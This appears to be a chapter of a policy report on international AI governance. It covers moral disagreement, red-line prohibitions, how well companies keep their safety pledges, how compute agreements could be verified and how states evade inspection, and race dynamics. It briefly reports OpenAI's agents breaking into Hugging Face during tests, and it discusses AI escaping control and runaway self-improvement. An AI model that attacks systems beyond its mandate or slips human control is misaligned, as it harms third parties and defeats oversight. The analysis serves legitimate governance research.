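The best-known evidence of moral disagreement comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors chose whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were people or pets, and in whether they were crossing legally. By 2018 Edmond Awad and his colleagues had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

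Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For example, young people were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old people. Visitors also strongly preferred saving people over pets, and more lives over fewer.

The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, which fell into three clusters. The "Western" cluster included North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" cluster included many Asian and Islamic countries, and the "Southern" cluster included Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, which also had a weaker preference for people over pets.

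Critics doubt that these choices reveal what people want from a machine. The participants were volunteers, and most were young, educated men, as Awad and his colleagues acknowledged. The website also gave them no option to treat everyone equally. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option, most people took it where the potential victims differed in traits such as sex or social status. A popular preference is also not necessarily a good rule. A German government commission had decided in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by any personal features.

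The Moral Machine results are less discouraging for international rules than their reputation suggests. The clusters of countries mostly shared the same preferences and differed in how strongly they held them. The study also did not cover what diplomats need to agree on, which is what counts as a fair system, a private life or a human decision. They don't need to agree on which pedestrian a car should hit.

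### The same words with different meanings

Fairness is hard to define even without cultural differences. Suppose a court uses AI to predict which defendants will commit another crime. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants will, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. In each group, the system catches 80% of the future offenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who won't reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). Mathematicians have proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect system can make all three percentages equal across the groups. Two governments can therefore both endorse fairness but set conflicting requirements for AI systems.

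Governments already disagree in practice about what fairness means. European law treats a rule as discriminatory if it puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended that effect. In April 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to stop relying on that idea as far as they could. Many developing countries use "fairness" to mean an equitable division of computing power between nations.

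States also disagree about whom privacy laws should restrain. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) describes the legal scholar Anu Bradford's contrast between an American approach that relies on markets, a European one that relies on rights and a Chinese one centred on the state. China's 2021 privacy law is strict with companies but leaves the government wide access to personal data. China has also built one of the world's largest surveillance systems while endorsing the UNESCO Recommendation's rule against mass surveillance. It can do both because the Recommendation does not define the term and no one has the power to rule on a breach.

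"Human control" is the phrase that matters most for irreversible harm, and it may be the vaguest. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. In 2018 China proposed a definition of autonomous weapons with five features, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A ban based on that definition would not cover a drone that its operator could switch off. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that humans must always control life-and-death decisions. Because the phrase is so vague, hardly any government would object to this, and each could carry on much as before.

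### Agreeing without a shared moral theory

John Rawls argued that people who disagree about what is right can still live under common rules if they reach an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic and an atheist might both defend freedom of worship, the Catholic because faith must be free to be sincere and the atheist because the state should stay out of religion.

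Rawls distinguished this kind of consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while the balance of power makes it worth keeping. His example was a treaty between two states with opposing aims. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would almost certainly start as a truce. Rawls thought a truce could grow into a consensus. He believed this had happened with religious tolerance in Europe, though it took generations.

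In Cass Sunstein's alternative, the "incompletely theorised agreement", people settle a particular case without having to agree on deeper principles. A bishop, an economist and a general could have different reasons for supporting a ban on using AI to design a plague, and they would not have to discuss them.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. Some researchers and campaigners worry about the harm AI does now, and others about what much more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas argued that the two camps should set their disagreement aside and work together on policies that both have reason to want.

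The idea only partly applies to states. It addresses disagreements over principle, but governments that share every principle may still want to win a race. An agreement on specific cases also gives little guidance on new ones, and AI produces new cases every few months.

States can agree that a specific practice is wrong and still fail to ban it by treaty because they disagree about the broader principle, as happened with human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning human babies, a practice hardly any government defended. The United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which several countries wanted to allow. After almost four years, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by only 84 votes to 34.

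### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Red lines apply Sunstein's approach to AI. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that all parties agree to prohibit outright. Diplomats can list these prohibitions without settling what good AI would look like.

Civil-society groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people had signed by then, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, and the number later passed 300. The signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers, 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and Pachocki of OpenAI. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and have it operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

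The campaign left the choice of red lines to governments and offered only examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as

- letting it launch nuclear weapons,
- letting weapons kill without meaningful human control,
- using it for social scoring and mass surveillance,
- passing it off as a human being.

Other prohibitions concern what AI systems can do. They would ban deploying a system that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, developing one that can copy or greatly improve itself without explicit human permission, and building one that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. A treaty would contain a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

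The organisers also proposed that states endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva produce a fuller list in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would start them. This plan was more modest than the headline demand, because even if every step had worked, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026 and there would have been no rules to enforce.

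As of 5 December 2026, states have not met the deadline and almost certainly won't in the remaining weeks. The meetings in New Delhi and Geneva did not produce an agreed list of prohibitions. In September the UN's human-rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 22 September, exactly a year after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

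On 23 November Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If they take the full year, they will finish almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He was speaking at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where participants also called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and for shared computing power for poorer countries.

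The campaign held six workshops in five countries and reports that the same six dangers came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is encouraging but weak evidence of shared standards, because people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are likely to want some. The United States and China had also agreed before the campaign began that humans should control nuclear weapons. That was probably the easiest limit to agree on, since neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

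Other lines become unclear when we apply them. One of the campaign's examples would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI had not released them, and a site that hosts AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. The ban on self-improvement without human permission has a larger gap, because OpenAI is deliberately pursuing recursive self-improvement and its managers could give permission.

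Red lines also suit some routes to irreversible harm better than others. They can forbid the specific acts involved in releasing a pathogen or staging a coup, but they hardly fit a gradual loss of human influence, because no single decision to buy an AI system or dismiss a worker crosses a line.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western researchers. It proposes that in doubtful cases, developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a line, for example through experiments or mathematical proofs. A regulator would not need to prove danger. This requirement comes close to the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticised. If nobody yet knows how to give such a demonstration for a frontier model, the rule amounts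 to a ban, and governments should say so before adopting it.

### How a principle acquires force

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Many lists of AI principles resemble the principles of medical ethics, which do influence how doctors behave, and he asked why the same approach should work for software developers. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe a legal duty to the patient, whereas developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with the public's. Medicine also has a long professional tradition that defines good practice, and tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as consent forms and ethics committees. Doctors who betray a patient can lose their licence, but AI developers aren't licensed.

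Mittelstadt concluded that the apparent agreement on principles may hide deep political and moral disagreement. His comparison explains why the lists have changed so little, but governments created many of the conditions he describes in medicine, and they could do the same for AI. Guterres similarly told the Security Council in November that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account".

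Legislators can write a principle into a statute, as the EU did with its AI Act. California did so in an unusual way with SB-53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes companies' voluntary commitments enforceable, which also gives them a reason to commit to as little as possible.

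Technical standards turn a word like "robust" into something an engineer can check. Companies usually follow them voluntarily, but a law can give them force. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the official European standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Those standards were late, which is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. A standard can also measure the wrong thing. Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, but the certificate covers how they organise their work and doesn't show that any model is safe.

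Governments can also use procurement to enforce a principle, by refusing to buy AI that falls short of it. This works quickly and needs no new treaty, but a government may itself want AI for uses the principle forbids. In early 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to drop two limits from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, correspond to two of the campaign's red lines.

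A government can make a principle a condition of selling in its market. If the market is large, this gives the government influence over foreign companies that never agreed to the principle. But China uses the same power to require that public chatbots uphold "core socialist values". A company can satisfy both the EU and China by selling a different version in each. Separate versions work for rules about what a chatbot says, but they do not help with a model that is dangerous before anyone sells it.

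### Have companies kept their promises?

Ethical principles would need much less legal backing if companies reliably kept voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies had kept eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights, and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the team then settled the rest.

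The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, which matters here because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. The scores are based on public evidence, so a company might protect its weights well but score zero because it hasn't described how. Some of the scoring was also generous, since companies that don't generate images or audio got full marks for labelling them.

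The promises made at the Seoul summit in 2024 were bolder. Twenty companies eventually signed them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but the three Chinese signatories and five others, including France's Mistral, had not done so. One of the Chinese companies, Zhipu, has since signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines under its new name, Z.ai.

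Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve existing frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" to describe when they would stop development, and several judged their own risks relative to their competitors', so all of them could relax their standards together. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap is not due to a lack of ideas. Stelling and her colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

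The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asks outside experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, no company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risks, and six of the nine failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

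| Company | White House promises with public evidence, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall result, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The lower numbers in the second column suggest that companies keep easy promises, such as publishing what a model can do, more readily than they commit to demanding ones. These numbers do not show that companies got worse, because the columns measure different things. The weakened promises to pause are the most worrying result for anyone concerned about irreversible harm. A promise to stop is only tested when a company has something valuable to lose by stopping, and four of the leading developers loosened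 theirs as their models became more powerful.

Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026. The next day it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, in signing an accord with Trump at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although the text says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

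Wang and colleagues studied the 2023 promises and recommended that future ones be precise, suited to each kind of company and open to public verification. The new accord does not define "robust" and sets much the same terms for Nvidia, which makes chips, as for Anthropic, which makes models. The outside auditor is an improvement, but the auditor's report goes to the audited company's board.

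## Could a breach of an international AI agreement be detected?

An auditor who reports to a company's own board does little to reassure a foreign government. If the United States and China agreed to limit their largest training runs, each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing the secrets of its own. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders, but that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

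### Why inspectors would watch chips

To build a frontier model, a developer needs algorithms, data and chips. Chips are the hardest of these to hide, because 100,000 of them fill large buildings, while algorithms and data fit on disks that someone could carry in a bag. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that inspectors concentrate on chips. Electricity is also hard to hide, but it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would be far more intrusive than accounting for chips.

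Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore see nearly every new advanced chip.

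The number of chips a forbidden training run needs depends on how long the developer can wait. Researchers often use Nvidia's H100 as a standard unit. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second at its peak, and training achieves perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would therefore take one chip 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, which is about 2.9 million chip-days.

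| Number of chips | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 8 years |

A developer needs at least tens of thousands of chips to train the model while it is still useful. A data centre with 100,000 chips draws about 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes.

Much of the later work on verification builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under Shavit's plan, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Developers record enough about every training run to explain the snapshots, and governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can stockpile them secretly. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips.

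Inspectors can catch a large training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 100,000 of them for a month-long run, and each of those chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average. About 95% of those chips will hold at least one snapshot, so a chip drawn at random from the full million has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence. The chance that inspectors draw n chips and find nothing is 0.905ⁿ, which falls below 10% when n reaches 24, so checking 24 chips gives a 90% chance of catching the run.

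If only 1,000 chips took part, inspectors would have to check about 2,400 chips in a month to have about a 90% chance of finding the run. But that run would last eight years, and inspectors would have about the same chance if they checked 24 chips a month throughout. Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a breach.

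Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021, so the number of inspectors is not the main obstacle. For the plan to work, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, trust the chips' records and check the developer's account of each run, and they can't yet do any of these.

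*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that could fill these gaps. They are security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Registries and inspections support several of these layers. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest point, so perfect monitoring of every known data centre would achieve little if the country had a large secret one.

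### Finding the chips

A registry would list who owns each advanced chip and where it is. It would reveal the size and location of a country's data centres, but nothing about its models. States have not set up an international registry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. The untraced chips probably have many owners, but nobody can currently prove it.

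New AI chips are much easier to track than old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make them. Inspectors could therefore record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it until its owner destroys it. Older chips will matter less as they wear out and faster ones replace them. But every year without a registry adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

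In a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry, and install cameras to show that nobody moves them between visits. A host government might worry about what else the inspectors would see. Shavit suggests removing the storage from the servers that hold the selected chips, then taking those servers to a neutral site, so that no foreigner has to enter the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with tests that destroy sample chips, are not yet feasible.

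Inspectors usually can't tell what chips are used for by counting them, but Scher and Thiergart propose restricting their use through the wiring between them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer written questions don't. A data centre could arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. This would hinder the training of large models, and inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. The limits would also hinder legitimate services that produce images or video, and they might fail if developers learned to train large models with less communication.

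Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without permission, but they reveal only what is visible from above. Large AI data centres have distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar limit, because a small data centre uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

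These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government were trying to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could not be ruled out, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. This is the most serious gap in the case for verification, since 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Their estimate relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

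### Finding out what the chips are doing

Suppose China declares that a data centre spent March training a medical model. American inspectors would want to verify this, but the code and weights that would prove it may be among China's most valuable secrets.

In Shavit's plan, each chip stores only a hash of its snapshot of the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but different weights would almost certainly produce a different hash, so the developer cannot later substitute a model that follows the rules.

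Baker and colleagues think features inside the chips could give inspectors the clearest view of what ran on them. Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced versions of the necessary security features. The UK's AISI has used some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially. However, individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, and a government would have far more money and unlimited access to its own chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

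Separate devices could avoid much of this problem, because the two governments could design them together and attach them to existing chips. Some would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use or temperature. Inspectors could then repeat random stretches of the declared training run on other computers and check whether the results are nearly the same.

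Both sides would have to trust those computers. The inspecting country could supply and guard the machines, while the host country controlled the room and everything that left it. The inspectors might learn only whether the run had passed. Nobody has built a data centre like this for rival states, and methods for catching forged training records are still incomplete.

Inspectors also need to know whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how the owner used 2.9 million of them, at most 100,000 are unaccounted for, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3.5% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. But small errors matter more when a country has many data centres. If it has 10 million chips and the measurements could be 5% too low everywhere, the error could hide the work of 500,000 chips, which could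 finish the run in six days. Baker and colleagues therefore consider external devices most suitable for rules that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

Some of these tools have reached the prototype stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which records network traffic and repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has set up a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the device is only a schematic design so far and would not help find undeclared chips.

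Amodo has an interest in calling verification possible. The public tests at Lucid are a better reason for optimism, because a method that has survived a competent attack deserves more trust than one nobody has attacked. But monitoring a country's data centres is a much larger task than monitoring a rack. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurements might require a device for every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them.

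### Asking the people who work there

Employees may know things that no sensor can measure, such as why their company is training a model. Inspectors could interview them in private, asking only questions that both governments had agreed on. Whistleblower programmes could offer anonymity and rewards. The main danger to the host country is that an employee might reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

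Companies and governments already use both methods in other fields, and neither method needs new technology. Both also work better when a project involves many people, as large AI projects do. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94%. With only 20 people, it would be 18%.

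Real employees do not decide independently whether to report a breach, because a government can frighten all of them at once or choose only loyal ones. Automation may further weaken detection by whistleblowers, because a laboratory would have fewer human researchers who could report a breach. People would still build and maintain the data centre, but they might not know which model it was training.

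National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's consent. They can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers, so they might find a site that no registry or satellite has revealed. They already do this kind of work, but outsiders don't know how well it would succeed against a secret AI project. An agency may also be unable to publish its evidence without revealing how it got it, so other countries would have to take its word. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This might reassure them about a breach by one of the two, but not about one that both wanted to overlook.

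### How soon could inspectors start?

The methods that depend on access are nearly ready, but those that would best protect secrets need years of work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades methods by technological readiness. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means no working prototype existed in 2025. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long some of the same methods would take to prepare.

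| Method | Readiness (Barnett and colleagues) | Preparation time (Scher and Thiergart) |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | High | Under a year |
| Counting chips in data centres | High | Under a year |
| Satellite images | Not graded | Under a year |
| Chips that report their own location | Low | 2–4 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | Not graded | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor attached to existing chips | Low | 2–3 years |
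| New AI chips with strong built-in security | Low | 3–5 years |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | No estimate |

These are estimates of engineering time, counted from when governments decide to do the work. Scher and Thiergart published theirs in November 2024. They thought an international registry would take less than a year to set up, but two years later it still does not exist.

Researchers disagree about how soon states could verify an AI agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions such as rapid gains in efficiency and easy training across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had the political will. Much of the disagreement comes from how much access each group expects governments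 to allow. Inspectors who can enter a building and read the code need less special equipment, but few governments would allow that outside a crisis.

It is also easier to verify that chips are switched off than what they are computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose gathering AI chips in monitored data centres and turning off any whose use inspectors could not verify. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this arrangement technically sufficient for known chips. It would be expensive, since the same chips may run hospitals' software or a bank's fraud checks, but some agreements could be verified this way without sophisticated tools.

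### Why a compute threshold wears out

A limit on training compute becomes less useful every year because developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes 1.25 × 10²⁵, which 10,000 H100s can do in 36 days instead of nine and a half months. If new chips are twice as fast by then, 10,000 of them can do it in 18 days. The site would be the same size in each case, so it would be no easier to see by satellite.

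States could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to cover more companies and smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Tracking new chips from the factory should keep working at lower thresholds, because inspectors follow each chip individually. If that tracking worked from the day an agreement began, inspectors would only have to search for chips hidden before then.

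Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They suggest using it to monitor the most advanced models and give societies time to prepare defences before weaker developers catch up. That time helps against published hacking models, but it helps less against a danger with no defence, where delay only postpones the harm.

A threshold for the original training run also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Developers train finished models further on particular skills, and they can get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that the size of the original run will remain a good measure of danger. A rule could also count later training, but running a model is harder to classify. A model that designs its own successor may look the same on a power meter as one that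 answers customers' questions. This is a problem for any agreement on recursive self-improvement, because much of the dangerous activity would be running models rather than training them.

Hardware also can't show whether a model is harmful. Shavit points out that developers use the same chips to train beneficial and harmful models, and that only the code and data differ. Even the code and data may not show whether a model is harmful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own computers, during tests that OpenAI had started. A registry and a perfect record of every computation would still have confirmed that the company was using its chips as it said.

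Inspectors can test a model's behaviour, and secure hardware could prove that they are testing the model the company uses. But the hardware can't prove that the tests would reveal a dangerous intention. A treaty that required "safe" models would therefore need better tests as well as better inspections, while one that limited computing could start with inspections alone.

### Large runs, small runs and deployment

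States could be most confident of detecting a breach if the agreement limited very large training runs. A run on 100,000 chips needs a big building, a great deal of power and many people, so several methods could detect it. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting the run and failed independently, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeded. Their failures might not be independent, because a well-hidden site might defeat more than one method. But a government considering a breach would also be uncertain about what the other side could see.

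Inspectors would be much less confident of detecting a run on 1,000 chips. Satellites would probably miss the data centre, and inspectors could mistake a small amount of undeclared computing for measurement error. They would depend mainly on chip tracking, informants and luck. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their system, partly to limit government intrusion. Enforcing every rule on the misuse of models would require policing people's personal computers, which Shavit opposes on ethical grounds. An agreement that tried to prevent every small but dangerous biological model could therefore either leave large gaps or require surveillance that many people would think the rule did not justify.

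Deployment is harder to verify than large-scale training because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on unauthorised development and leaves detecting unauthorised deployment to future work. If a company kept its weights in a few secure data centres, the tools that check declared training could eventually also check how the company used the model. But once a developer has published the weights, other people can run the model on computers that no inspector knows about.

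Military use would be the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues think that states today have very limited means of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, and that those means would still be limited after five years of serious effort. The devices move around, and armies do not want rivals to examine their software. If Bessent is right that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, each country will mostly have to trust the other to comply.

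## Would states keep an agreement, and who could punish a breach?

No police force can make the United States or China keep a treaty, and each can veto any penalty in the UN Security Council. An AI agreement between them would last only as long as both governments thought they were better off keeping it. That depends largely on whether each would hold back if it were sure the other was doing the same.

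### When holding back is rational

Suppose countries A and B can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, but their ranking matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its own.

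Now suppose both governments come to believe that a race has a 15% chance of ending in a disaster that would hit everyone, no matter who caused it. If the disaster would lower each country's payoff by 20, the expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3. Subtracting 3 from both countries' payoffs wherever at least one of them races gives a different game.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
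| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A should still race if B does, since −2 is better than −3. But if B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, though each would like to chase a passing hare. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A stag hunt is also easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

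Verification can make cheating a losing choice even if neither government fears a disaster. In the first table, let q be the probability that B discovers cheating early enough to start racing again and catch up. A cheater then gets 1 instead of 5 whenever B finds out, so cheating is worth 5 − 4q on average. That is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement once q is above one half. If both governments also expect a possible disaster to lower their payoffs from a race by 1, inspectors need to catch only a little over a quarter of breaches. Fear and inspections can therefore partly replace each other. But the calculation assumes that B can catch up. If AI soon designs its own successors, a lead of a few months might be permanent, and discovering the breach might not help B.

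*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. It says racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but that such an advantage would also make racing dangerous. The country behind would have good reason to steal the technology or attack before it was ready. A system that escaped control would be stronger than any army, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. In the paper's table, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing against a restrained rival only 2, so a country should hold back if it sees even a one-in-eight chance that its rival will. These numbers are as arbitrary as the ones above, and a government that trusts its engineers to control the system would choose others.

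The same paper gives an example in which fear of disaster is not enough to stop a government from building superintelligence. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, its self-interest favors building. An agreement would reverse this if it lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%.

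Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a pause is hardest when two countries are nearly level, because cutting corners might then decide who wins. If one is far ahead, it may choose to pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. If both are frightened enough of losing control of AI, each pauses whatever the other does.

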